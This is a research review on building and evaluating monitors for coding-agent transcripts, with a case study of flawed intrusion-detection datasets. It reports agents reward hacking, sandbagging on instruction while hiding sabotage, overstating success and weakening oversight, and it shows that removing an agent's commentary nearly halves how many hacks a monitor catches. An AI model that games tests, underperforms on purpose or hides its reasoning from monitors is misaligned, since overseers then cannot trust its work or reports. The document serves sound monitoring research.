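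The main analysis asks how each feature of a run relates to success. Pooling all the runs would mix differences within a configuration with differences between configurations, so Ma and colleagues calculated a separate effect for each configuration:

$$r=1-\frac{2U}{n_1n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of resolved and unresolved runs, and $U$ is the number of pairs of one resolved and one unresolved run in which the resolved run has the higher value, with ties counting half. A positive $r$ means that resolved runs tend to have lower values. For the number of turns, the weighted average of $r$ across configurations was 0.32, which corresponds to the resolved run having fewer turns in about 66% of pairs. For these features, 119 configurations had enough resolved and unresolved runs to include.

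The next question is whether the 119 effects agree. Some disagreement is inevitable because each estimate is noisy, so the study measures how much there is beyond that:

$$Q=\sum_m w_m(r_m-\bar r)^2,\qquad I^2=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{K-1}{Q}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of configurations, $\bar r$ is the weighted average effect, and the weights $w_m$ are larger for more precise estimates. If every configuration had the same true effect, $Q$ would be about $K-1$, or 118, and $I^2$ would be near zero. For error rate, the share of turns that return an error, $I^2$ was 69.4%. This implies a $Q$ of about 386, more than three times the value expected from noise alone. Ma and colleagues call a feature configuration-specific if its $I^2$ is 75% or more, and 10 of the 13 features were. None was close to the 25% below which they call a feature universal.

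They also counted the direction of each effect. A lower error rate went with success in 47 configurations and with failure in 48.

| Feature of the run | Lower goes with success | Higher goes with success | $I^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 111 | 4 | 91.4% |
| Returning to earlier action patterns | 113 | 3 | 90.3% |
| Variety of action sequences | 106 | 9 | 91.5% |
| Switching back and forth | 102 | 8 | 88.9% |
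| Error rate | 47 | 48 | 69.4% |
| Actions around a recent error | 37 | 63 | 72.9% |
| Share of actions that are tests | 29 | 55 | 75.7% |
| Share that are exploration | 61 | 44 | 89.4% |
| Share that are edits | 60 | 42 | 88.7% |

Each of the first four features kept the same direction of effect almost everywhere, but the size of the effect varied a lot, so "shorter is better" transfers between scaffolds more safely than a rule such as "stop after 40 turns". The four features are closely related, and Ma and colleagues treat them as measures of a single property, how complicated the run was. Common advice held up less consistently. Running a test after an edit was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

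Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that errors mean different things in different workflows. When a scaffold is built around long exploration, few errors may indicate that the agent found the right code quickly, whereas many errors in a scaffold built around a tight loop of editing and testing may indicate that the agent kept working through failing tests.

The 47 to 48 split is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone would also tend to produce an even split if error rate had no effect in any configuration. The $I^2$ of 69.4% makes it unlikely that chance alone explains the results, but it does not show how many of the 95 configurations have a real effect in the direction counted.

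Ma and colleagues then examined what explains the disagreement. Scaffold identity explained 64% of the variance in how turns affect success, and model family explained 10%. The comparison favours the scaffold, since a statistical model with 43 scaffold categories can fit noise much better than one with six model families. When the researchers shuffled the scaffold labels at random, the labels still explained 33% of the variance on average across the features, and 45% at the 95th percentile. The result for turns is above that 95th percentile, but the result for error rate, 35.5%, is below it, so the study gives no good reason to attribute the split on errors to the scaffold.

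The data are also limited because developers chose which configurations to submit and tended to pick their best, so most scaffolds appear with models from only one family. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that task difficulty could produce some of the reversals, because configurations solve different sets of tasks. Each scaffold also combines a prompt, tools and limits, and the data don't isolate the effect of each.

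The measurements may contain artifacts. The study needed 45 parsers, and although its action labels agreed well with human annotation, the check covered 500 turns from only 5 of the 43 scaffolds. The study found errors by searching tool outputs for text that indicates them, so agents could appear to make fewer errors if their scaffold prints error messages in an unusual format.

### Why shorter runs succeed

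Of the features in the study, the number of turns has the strongest average link with success, but even that link has several possible explanations. According to Rombaut, the scaffold may force runs to stop early, search the code efficiently, or have a low step limit. Task difficulty is another possible explanation, since an agent may take longer on a hard bug and also be more likely to fail.

Step limits alone can create much of the difference in length between failed and successful runs. Suppose successful runs take 20 steps on average, and failing agents keep trying until the scaffold stops them. Failed runs would then be 1.5 times as long as successful ones with a limit of 30 steps, and 12.5 times as long with a limit of 250, even though the agent is the same. A length threshold learned from one archive would therefore reflect that archive's step limit.

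In a fixed pipeline, transcript length may not indicate whether the agent solved the task. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared SWE-agent and Agentless on 289 tasks. SWE-agent averaged 20.4 steps on tasks that both solved and 36.8 on tasks that neither solved. Agentless averaged 13.0 on both groups because its sequence of stages is fixed in code.

The pattern can also reverse. Li and colleagues found that solved tasks took more model calls than failed ones in 18 of 20 configurations on one benchmark and 17 of 20 on another, but in only 1 of 21 on a third. A researcher can use Rombaut's catalogue to see which explanations are possible for a given scaffold, but not to determine which is right, because he ran no agents.

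### Recognising a scaffold by its habits

Oderinwale also tested how well a simple predictor could guess an agent's next action from its actions so far. For Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent, the predictor was right 50% of the time, against a baseline of 18%. For the same model in Agentless, it was right 82% of the time, against a baseline of 31%. The scaffold's program therefore determines much of what looks like the agent's choice in an Agentless transcript. A narrow range of actions can also make agents predictable. For agents in Moatless, the predictor was right 73% of the time, but the baseline was 65%.

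Oderinwale's classifier used such habits to attribute unseen transcripts to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Moving one model between two scaffolds changed its mix of actions about as much as moving between generations of a model family. The divergences were 0.533 and 0.518, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). However, only one model in the study appears in more than one scaffold, so the distinctive habits of DARS-Agent and Moatless could partly come from the DeepSeek models inside them.

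Badertdinov and Golubev's results suggest that deleting tool names before training a monitor is not enough to hide which system produced a transcript. They summarised each system with eight measures of behaviour, such as how often it searched and whether it inspected its changes at the end, and left out tool names, outcomes and token counts. Matching these profiles across different code repositories identified the exact combination of model, scaffold and settings from 111 candidates 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. Accuracy was 85.5% among systems that shared one generic scaffold, so models have recognisable habits as well. Some systems had run on different mixes of tasks, which may have made the matching easier.

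### Checks before reuse

Researchers usually test a classifier on a random sample of transcripts held out from training. This does not show whether the classifier relies on harness artifacts, because the same scaffolds appear in both the training and test sets. A stricter test is to train on transcripts from all scaffolds but one, test on transcripts from the remaining one, and repeat this for each scaffold.

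In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model in two ways on transcripts from four scaffolds, then tested whether the training carried over to a fifth. On the four training scaffolds, the success rate rose by an average of 0.48 and 0.77 percentage points. On the fifth, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The gains on the first four were so small that a similar gain on the fifth could have gone undetected. Success rates varied far more between scaffolds, from an average of 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

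Testing a monitor on a held-out scaffold can miss artifacts that scaffolds share. DARS-Agent's developers copied and modified SWE-agent's code, so training a monitor on one exposes it to much of the other. Transcripts from a single benchmark may also share task wording and file paths even when their scaffolds differ. If a monitor fails on a held-out scaffold, the failure may come from the model running in it rather than the scaffold itself, which is hard to rule out when most scaffolds appear with only one model family.

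Another check is an artifact-only baseline. The analyst trains a classifier using only features the harness set, such as the scaffold version, tool list, step limit and directory names, and measures how well it predicts the label. Suppose 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the benign transcripts came from scaffold A. A classifier that knows only whether a transcript came from A has an AUROC of 0.80 without using any of the agent's actions. If a monitor that reads the full transcripts scores 0.85, that is little evidence that it can recognize the labeled behavior.

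The comparison should include a baseline with shuffled labels, to show how well the classifier does by chance. Le and colleagues used this baseline to test whether a score in their training data, which measures how well a run did relative to other runs on the same task, revealed which scaffold had produced the run. The score predicted the scaffold 4.48 percentage points better than shuffled labels did when they calculated it across all four scaffolds, but they found no detectable leak when they calculated it within each scaffold. Comparing runs only with others from the same scaffold may therefore remove some artifacts.

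A low artifact-only score does not rule out scaffold effects. The classifier tests only the features the analyst included, and the agent's behaviour can itself reveal the scaffold. The classifier can also miss a signal whose meaning changes between scaffolds. For example, errors might predict cheating in scaffold A and honesty in scaffold B, with cheating equally common in both. The scaffold's name would then predict nothing about cheating, but a monitor trained on A will fail on B. A high score is ambiguous because it may reflect a real difference in behaviour. One scaffold may leave the project's version history open, so that its agents really do cheat more.

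The most direct check is to rerun a sample of the tasks in the target harness. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. With one scored run per task, a five-task lead could be chance, but a 24-task swing between harnesses is much less likely to be. Reweighting the OpenHands transcripts alone would not have revealed the swing, and a shorter benchmark built from old results could miss a similar one.

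Reruns cost money, and how much depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness. Cost can keep samples small, and small samples can miss rare behaviour. Finding no cases in 50 reruns is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. If the provider has updated the model since the original test, the rerun changes both the model and the harness. Running the same sample again in the old harness separates the two effects, provided that the old model or harness is still available. The result also applies only to the harness version tested, and harnesses change quickly. The mini-swe-agent runs in Ma and colleagues' data span versions 0.0.0 to 1.17.2.

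## An earlier case: network intrusion detection data

Security researchers had the same problem a generation earlier. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the network traffic of an air force base to test intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for break-ins. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work. Other researchers then used the recorded traffic for years to train and compare their own detectors, and some of those detectors turned out to recognise features of the simulation instead of the attacks.

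### A simulated air force base

The evaluation described in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, 2000) measured how many attacks each detector caught and how many false alarms it raised. The researchers wanted the results to show developers where their systems were weak, and they wanted data that anyone could share. They ruled out recording traffic on a real base because that would have exposed private information. They considered removing the private details from real traffic and inserting attacks into it, but they would have had to check every email and file, and they expected the insertion to leave artifacts. They therefore simulated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks on an isolated network.

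Software imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to remote machines. A few computers looked like thousands to the rest of the network. Some emails were random text in which pairs of words appeared as often as they did in about 10,000 real messages. The team launched scripted attacks amid this simulated traffic and recorded the packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The 1998 data contained seven weeks of labelled training traffic and two weeks of unlabelled test traffic.

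The second round used more than 200 attacks of 58 types. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports that the best systems caught 72% of the older, undisguised attacks but only 19% of the new ones. Most systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day. The team warned readers not to misinterpret that figure, because the simulated traffic was light and the mix of traffic barely changed. By then more than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 recordings.

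### McHugh's critique

McHugh's main objection in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) was that nobody had shown that the simulated background traffic would set off false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory had matched the volume of each service and the wording of emails, but neither determines how often a detector raises a false alarm. Real networks also carry a steady stream of malformed packets from badly written software. Some of these packets look like attacks, and the published descriptions of the simulation did not mention them. A detector that flagged anything unusual would do well in the simulation but overwhelm its operator with false alarms on a real network.

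The traffic was also very light. The days McHugh sampled averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. The evaluators reported false alarms per day, so light traffic made every detector look better. McHugh estimated that the daily count could be 10 to 100 times higher on a busier network. The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights and only 64 scans for weak points, although scans were by far the most common attack in practice.

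McHugh did accept one result, the systems' poor performance on new attacks. He agreed with a reviewer that it was beyond question, because it hardly depended on the background traffic. The false alarm rates did depend on that traffic, and he thought they deserved little weight until someone validated it. He worked mainly from published descriptions, so he could point out missing evidence but could not show that any detector had benefited from an artifact.

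### A detector that should not work

Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found such a detector among their own. They had reported in *PHAD* (2001) that it caught 72 of 201 attacks at ten false alarms a day. They later realised that it caught many of them through a field called time to live (TTL), a number from 0 to 255 in the header of every packet. The sender sets the number, each router on the way lowers it by one, and a router discards the packet when the number reaches zero, so that lost packets don't circulate forever.

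Many attack packets in the 1999 data arrived with a TTL of 126 or 253, one lower than the background traffic, as if they had passed through an extra router. In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (2003), Mahoney and Chan suggest that this happened because different machines produced the attacks and the background. Lincoln Laboratory had launched its attacks from a separate machine to make them easier to verify. This was sensible for the original test, but it probably let any detector that read the TTL identify the attacks.

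To test how well a detector could perform by relying on such artifacts, Mahoney and Chan wrote one "that could not possibly work". It looks at a single byte of each packet that asks to open a connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it records the values that occur in that byte, and afterwards it raises an alarm at any other value.

The list for the TTL byte is short because the simulated training traffic contained only 9 of the 256 possible values. The background traffic in the test came from the same simulation, so its values were nearly always on the list and caused few false alarms. An attack packet with a TTL of 126, which was not on the list, set off an alarm regardless of what the attack did. TTL values vary more on a real network because ordinary visitors use many kinds of computer and many routes. Mahoney and Chan counted 177 values in traffic from a university server.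 A detector trained on that traffic would probably have 126 on its list and miss the same attack, while harmless visitors with rarer values would set off false alarms.

The TTL version caught 24 of 177 attacks with 4 false alarms. A version that read the third byte of the sender's address caught 79, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55%. The address worked so well because only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the simulated training traffic, compared with 24,924 on the university server. In the simulation, a new address was a good sign of an attack, even on a public web server, where new visitors should be normal.

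Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal number of hours from the university server, shifting the timestamps so that both seemed to come from the same network. The detector's list of normal values became the union of the two lists:

$$A_{\text{mixed}}=A_{\text{simulated}}\cup A_{\text{real}}$$

A longer list makes an attack less likely to stand out. The TTL version now caught 5 attacks and raised 43 false alarms. The address version raised no alarms, presumably because real visitors' addresses had already included all 256 values of that byte.

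### Mixed traffic and five full detectors

Mahoney and Chan repeated the test with five full detectors, four of them their own. For each attack a detector caught, they judged whether the feature that triggered the alarm was plausibly related to the attack. For example, a strange sender address is plausible evidence of an attack that forges its address, but not of an attack on a public web server. The table gives the results for their four systems, each limited to 100 false alarms over the two test weeks.

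| Detector | Caught, simulated traffic | Of which plausible | Caught, mixed traffic | Of which plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| PHAD (without TTL) | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |

The fifth detector, SPADE, fell from six attacks to one or two in the mode that used sender addresses.

Across the four systems, implausible detections fell by 84%, from 156 to 25. Plausible ones also fell, by 48%, from 157 to 81, so artifacts are unlikely to explain the whole decline. Real traffic is more varied and causes more false alarms, so a detector has to raise its threshold to stay within the limit of 100. The ranking of the four systems did not change, so testing on the simulated traffic alone would have identified the same system as best. However, a comparison of four related systems by the same two researchers is weak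 evidence that rankings generally carry over.

The study is also limited because all its real traffic came from one server and included some attacks. Mahoney and Chan also call their rules for plausibility somewhat subjective.

### Duplicate records in KDD Cup 1999

Many researchers never handled the packets and worked instead from a table used in the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition held in 1999. Each row summarises one connection from the 1998 recordings. UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the competition's task description, lists columns such as the connection's duration, the bytes sent and the number of failed logins. The training data had about five million rows, each labelled as normal or as a particular attack. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, by Engen, Vincent and Phalp, reports that researchers used this table widely for nearly a decade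 and that their published findings disagreed.

Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* that the table has no columns for TTL or sender address, so it doesn't have the artifacts that Mahoney and Chan had found. But it does have many duplicate rows, because a flooding attack sends almost the same packet many thousands of times and the table leaves out addresses and times. When Tavallaee and colleagues deleted the duplicates, the training data shrank by 78%, from 4,898,431 rows to 1,074,992, and the test data by 75%, from 311,027 to 77,289.

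Two flooding attacks made up more than 71% of the test rows, and normal connections another 19%. A classifier that recognised those two attacks and labelled everything else normal would therefore have been right about 90% of the time, but it would have missed every other kind of attack. These include attacks in which an intruder takes control of a machine, which usually do more harm and produce only a few rows.

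Duplicates also undermine testing on held-out data. Many researchers drew their training and test rows at random from the original training set, so copies of the same row could end up in both. Tavallaee and colleagues trained each of seven standard methods on three samples. All 21 classifiers were right on 98% of the original training rows and 87% of the test rows, which made it hard to tell a good method from a poor one.

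Tavallaee and colleagues' corrected dataset, NSL-KDD, keeps one copy of each row and then favours rows that some of the 21 classifiers got wrong. This makes it better for comparing methods, but no more like real network traffic. Deleting the repeats alone cut the share of attacks in the training data from 80% to 24%, and neither figure is an estimate of how common attacks are on any network. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledge that NSL-KDD still has some of the problems McHugh described.

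The original table is still easy to get. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, includes it as a ready-made dataset. In its catalogue entry *KDD Cup 1999*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE advises using the table "with reservations, if at all".

### Errors in a successor, CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity designed CICIDS2017 to avoid the faults of the older datasets. It used a realistic network with varied machines and modern attacks, and published both the recordings and the software that turned them into rows. Because both were public, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen could trace each step of the dataset's creation, and they found errors in most steps (*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, 2021).

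Each side of a connection is supposed to send a closing message when it has finished, but the software ended its record at the first one and filed the leftover packets as a new connection with the same label. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. Many were labeled as attacks, although they don't show whether an attack took place.

The labels were also faulty because the dataset's creators did not check the content of connections. They labelled a connection as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during a certain period. In two classes of web attack, most of the connections contained no data from the attacker. One denial-of-service tool was supposed to hold connections open but sent the server requests to close them, so the attack did not work.

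Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records, and classifiers then scored higher than anyone had previously reported on the data. Correcting the DARPA traffic, by contrast, had lowered scores. Errors in a dataset can therefore raise or lower scores, and a high score doesn't prove that the data are sound. Engelen and colleagues found that many earlier studies of CICIDS2017 had assumed it did. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* describes further flaws in the labels and the packet capture. The leftover fragments also appear in the 2018 version of the dataset, which Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) examined in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*.

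### How far the comparison with agent transcripts goes

The causes of these failures also exist in agent evaluations. Evaluators stage tests because real records are private or contain too few cases. If they produce positive and benign examples in different ways, as Lincoln Laboratory did with its separate attack machine, a classifier can learn that difference, just as it can learn to recognise a scaffold. The same label errors can also occur if someone labels every run from a batch as misbehaviour without checking what the agent did.

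Artifacts are harder to remove from transcripts than from network data. An analyst can delete the TTL field, but a transcript can still reveal which system wrote it even after the tool names are removed. However, a person can often tell from a transcript what the agent was trying to do, which a TTL value cannot show.

Mahoney and Chan's remedy of adding real traffic afterwards also depended on the scripted attacks sending much the same packets with or without it. An agent acts on what it reads, and it may behave differently if it suspects a test. So if someone adds a real customer's messages to an old transcript, they can't assume that the agent would have made the same tool calls.

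A developer can still add whole benign transcripts from the target setting to a monitor's data. But if these replace the old benign transcripts, every positive example will come from the test setting and every benign one from the target setting, so the monitor can succeed by telling the two settings apart. Mahoney and Chan reduced this risk by keeping the simulated background traffic alongside the real traffic and by changing detectors that could have modelled the two separately.

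Agents also change faster than network protocols. The 1999 attacks were still usable in 2003 because a detector that learns normal traffic does not need up-to-date attacks. A new model release can change both how agents misbehave and how they do ordinary work, including which tools they tend to use and how much they write. A monitor's false positive rate may therefore rise after an update even if the agents behave no worse, and real benign transcripts collected before the update would not show the increase.

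## How the examples of misbehaviour were obtained

Developers who test a monitor on agent transcripts need examples of misbehaviour, and the way they get them can leave traces in the data, as Lincoln Laboratory's separate attack machine did. They can search old runs for misbehaviour, instruct agents to misbehave, plant optional shortcuts and see which agents take them, or edit misbehaviour into honest transcripts. Each method yields some kinds of misbehaviour more readily than others, so a monitor's score depends partly on the method used.

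### Why natural examples are scarce

An example is natural if the agent misbehaved on its own, and elicited if someone instructed or permitted it to. Natural misbehaviour is rare in most settings. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming tasks, cites METR's count of 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5 (2.3%) and reports a rate of 0.7% on its own unambiguous tasks. At 2.3%, an evaluator would need to collect and search about 43,000 runs to find 1,000 hacks.

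Rates in ordinary use are similar. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% had a severe case of an agent weakening review or monitoring without permission, and 1.8% had a severe case of one overstating its success. Agents misbehave more on hard tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on the tasks that take people longest. However, long runs also cost more to produce and read.

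Some kinds of misbehaviour hardly appear at all. When METR searched its own archive for natural sandbagging, it found none.

### Searching old runs

METR did that search while building MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which it created because it had no labelled data for checking its own monitors. The full dataset has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks, mostly from HCAST and RE-Bench, METR's collections of software and research tasks. In October 2025, METR released only the 7,179 transcripts on tasks that were already public, to keep test material out of future training data.

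| Label | Count | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 103 | Natural |
| Giving up early | 32 | Natural |
| Reasoning about features of the task | 15 | Natural |
| Other, such as awareness of being tested | 34 | Natural |
| Sandbagging-like behaviour | 1,505 | Elicited |
| Benign, reviewed by a person | 1,014 | Ordinary runs |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 | Ordinary runs |

The 103 reward-hacking labels belong to 98 runs, because a run can have more than one label. METR found these runs by looking for anomalous scores, by searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and by having language models classify some transcripts. A person then reviewed each one. This review removes false positives, but the dataset still lacks any hacks the search missed.

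METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how staff looked for hacks in RE-Bench by inspecting runs with surprisingly high scores. This method finds hacks that worked but misses failed ones, which leave ordinary or low scores. *Tmax* (2026), which describes the training of a small command-line agent, reports two clear cases of reward hacking. Both runs scored zero, so a search for high scores would have missed them. A keyword search would probably have found one, because the agent called its own solution cheating before submitting it.

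Keyword searches are more likely to find hacks that the agent openly discusses. Suppose agents openly discuss half of their hacks, and a search finds 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Eight in nine of the hacks in the dataset would then be openly discussed, so a monitor that relies on such discussion would catch a larger share of hacks in the dataset than in use. Searching with a language model has a similar effect, because the dataset will lack the hacks that model misses, and other models may well miss the same ones.

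The search also affects the benign transcripts. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign runs are mislabelled, which would be about 490 runs, or five times the number of known reward-hacking runs. On this group, even a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of 6%. METR therefore reports its monitor results only on the runs that people had reviewed.

The dataset also represents tasks unevenly, because only certain tasks can produce a score that looks anomalous. Comparing hacks with honest runs on the same problem, as *hacktrace* (2026) does, partly corrects for this. These biases are why METR warns that label frequencies in MALT are not base rates. The mix can be far more lopsided in other datasets. Harbor, a platform for running agent evaluations, distributes a test for monitors called RewardHackBench, in which only 154 of 1,000 transcripts are clean.

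### Telling agents to misbehave

METR found no natural sandbagging, so it wrote system prompts that told a model to underperform and to avoid getting caught through its code or messages. All 1,505 elicited runs are by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR chose this model because it followed such instructions far more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models, and because Anthropic's API showed its raw reasoning. The model sabotaged the task in 445 runs and refused in 419. The other runs include partial solutions, imitations of a weaker model and reasoning about the nature of the task.

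Prompting models to reward hack did not work well, so all of MALT's reward-hacking runs are natural, while nearly all its sandbagging runs are elicited. Comparing the two groups would mix the effect of prompting with the difference between the behaviours.

Because of the instruction, Claude often mentioned in its reasoning that it was supposed to sabotage the task, which would reveal the sabotage to any monitor. METR had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, remove such mentions. In one transcript, it changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task" and left the rest of the passage the same.

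METR put the reasoning in all runs through this editing step, including the benign ones, and its staff found no mistaken edits in the hundred runs they checked. If METR had edited only the elicited runs, a classifier could have appeared to detect sandbagging by recognising small patterns in the editing model's wording. Editing every run only partly prevents this. Benign reasoning seldom mentions an order to misbehave, so the editing model usually had nothing to change there, and almost all the sentences it rewrote are in positive examples.

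Editing also makes a model that was obeying an instruction appear to act on a wish of its own. This is acceptable in a test of whether monitors notice sabotage, but a researcher who reused the transcripts to study why models sabotage tasks would be studying motives the editor had written.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had more success eliciting reward hacking in *Terminal Wrench*. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and added a prompt telling the agent to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. In more than 40,000 runs, they found at least one apparent hack on 395 tasks, and after further attempts they confirmed 331 of those tasks as hackable. The dataset has 3,632 hacks by three models, along with 2,352 legitimate runs made without the prompt.

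The 331 tasks are about 18% of those tested. This percentage measures how many tasks an agent can hack when it is trying to, and doesn't show how often agents would try unasked. Bercovich and colleagues also put 1,441 hacking attempts that earned no reward in a separate category, whereas in MALT, METR labels a run as positive if the agent attempted the behaviour, even if it failed.

The mix of models in the dataset also depended on how readily each model followed the prompt. When prompted to hack, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved the task legitimately in 42% of runs, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A dataset of elicited hacks contains more examples from models that comply, which are not necessarily the models that hack most without being prompted.

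An agent told to find a way around the tests is likely to write about doing so. Bercovich and colleagues tested how much a monitor depends on these statements by having GPT-5.4 score three versions of each hack.

| Version of the hack | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning reworded to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| All of the agent's commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% |

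The AUROC falls only slightly, but the share of hacks caught at a usable threshold nearly halves. Bercovich and colleagues edited the hacks but not the legitimate runs, whose average suspicion score is the same in all three rows. The last row therefore compares hacks without commentary to legitimate runs with it, a flaw that METR's procedure avoids. GPT-5.4 might have found the legitimate runs more or less suspicious without their commentary, so the 44% could be too high or too low. A classifier trained on such data could do well just by checking whether a transcript contains commentary.

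In 1,216 runs in the dataset, the agent received the hacking prompt but solved the task legitimately. Using these as the benign transcripts would be a better control because both groups would have the same prompt, although 84% of these runs are by Claude.

Once elicited examples are in a public dataset, other researchers may use them as examples of a different behaviour. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined MALT with ten other datasets into one benchmark for detecting reward hacking. Its 286 positive examples from MALT include runs labelled as sabotage. MALT has 126 natural runs with the other labels the benchmark accepted, so at least 160 of the 286 must be runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was following an order to fail. Four of the strongest monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, another set of tool-use transcripts, than on the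 other sources. Quan and colleagues caution that length, format, elicitation and labelling all differ between the two groups, so the gap has no single clear cause. The benchmark records whether each example was elicited, so users can separate elicited examples from natural ones.

### Planting optional shortcuts

An evaluator can also build an artificial setting in which agents have an opportunity to cheat, and leave the choice to them, so that any misbehaviour is natural. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) does this with three machine-learning tasks on synthetic data. The agent writes a program that makes predictions, and can check the program's score on a public test set any number of times. Each task contains a shortcut that raises this score but does not help on a hidden test set. In two tasks the agent can also make honest progress. In the third there is nothing to learn,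 and an honest agent would report that.

Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of the tasks, and two language models judged the results. On average they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. The rate varied even more between tasks, from 16.3% to 82.5%, so the overall rate depends as much on the choice of shortcuts as on the agents. A prompt that warned against invalid methods lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

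Prasad and colleagues turned to these tasks after trying to provoke cheating in existing AI research tasks. Telling agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results, or setting them impossible targets, produced no clear cases. In a different research task, the team deleted four rules that forbade particular kinds of cheating, and agents then cheated in four of five runs. Whether those runs count as cheating depends on the definition, since nobody had told the agents that the methods were forbidden.

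Reusing BaitBench's labels also requires care, for a similar reason. Under their instructions, the judges count a submission as reward hacking if it scores well on the public evaluation but badly on the hidden set, even if the agent got there by ordinary optimisation. Some positive examples may therefore be honest mistakes. A further judge examined the runs that both original judges had flagged. For six of the seven agents, it found signs that the agent recognised the problem in at least 88% of these runs. For Kimi, the seventh, it found no such signs in 47%.

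The benign label is also imprecise. In the task with nothing to learn, agents often broke their instructions by consulting off-limits answers, but the judges did not count this as reward hacking if the final submission did not use those answers. A developer who trained a monitor on those runs as benign examples would teach it to ignore this kind of rule-breaking.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) uses no judges. It adds a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and software records any access to that folder. The record is exact, but every planted folder has the same name, so a classifier trained on the transcripts could succeed by looking for that name. The software also flags open and concealed access alike. In one flagged run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read a file in the folder and offered to redo the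 work without it.

Planting reveals only the misbehaviour that the planter thought of. If an agent cheats in some other way, the software marks the run as clean, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. Model rankings may also not hold for other kinds of cheating. The team ran four of the models on two other benchmarks, ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often in the team's own tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench. Each model hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and at most 2% of those in EvilGenie.

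### Editing transcripts

A developer who needs rare kinds of misbehaviour can write them into existing records. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning Autoresearch* to build HackBench, which tests whether monitors can identify the exact commands in which a research agent cheated. Their agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and their hacks were of only a few types, so the team had a language model, GLM-5.2, insert hacking commands into real transcripts and change later outputs to match. Two other models audited the results, and people settled the cases where those models disagreed. The benchmark has 128 edited transcripts and 41 natural ones.

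The main advantage of inserting hacks is that the team knows where each one is. The typical transcript has 264 commands, one of which is a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of hacking commands it found with the share of its flags that were right.

Editing can make a hack easier or harder to detect, because everything around it in the transcript comes from an agent that did not commit it. An agent that really hacked might have mentioned the hack in its reasoning, and a monitor reading the edited transcript doesn't get that clue. A real agent might also have stopped working on its honest solution afterwards, and mismatches like this between the hack and the rest of the run may help a monitor spot the hack. The inserted commands may also differ in style from the original agent's. They cover only the eight types of hack on the team's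 list.

GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the candidates for the 41 natural examples and was later one of the eight monitors tested. The benchmark is unlikely to include hacks that it overlooked, which may have helped its score. All 169 transcripts contain a hack, so the results don't measure how often these monitors would accuse an honest agent.

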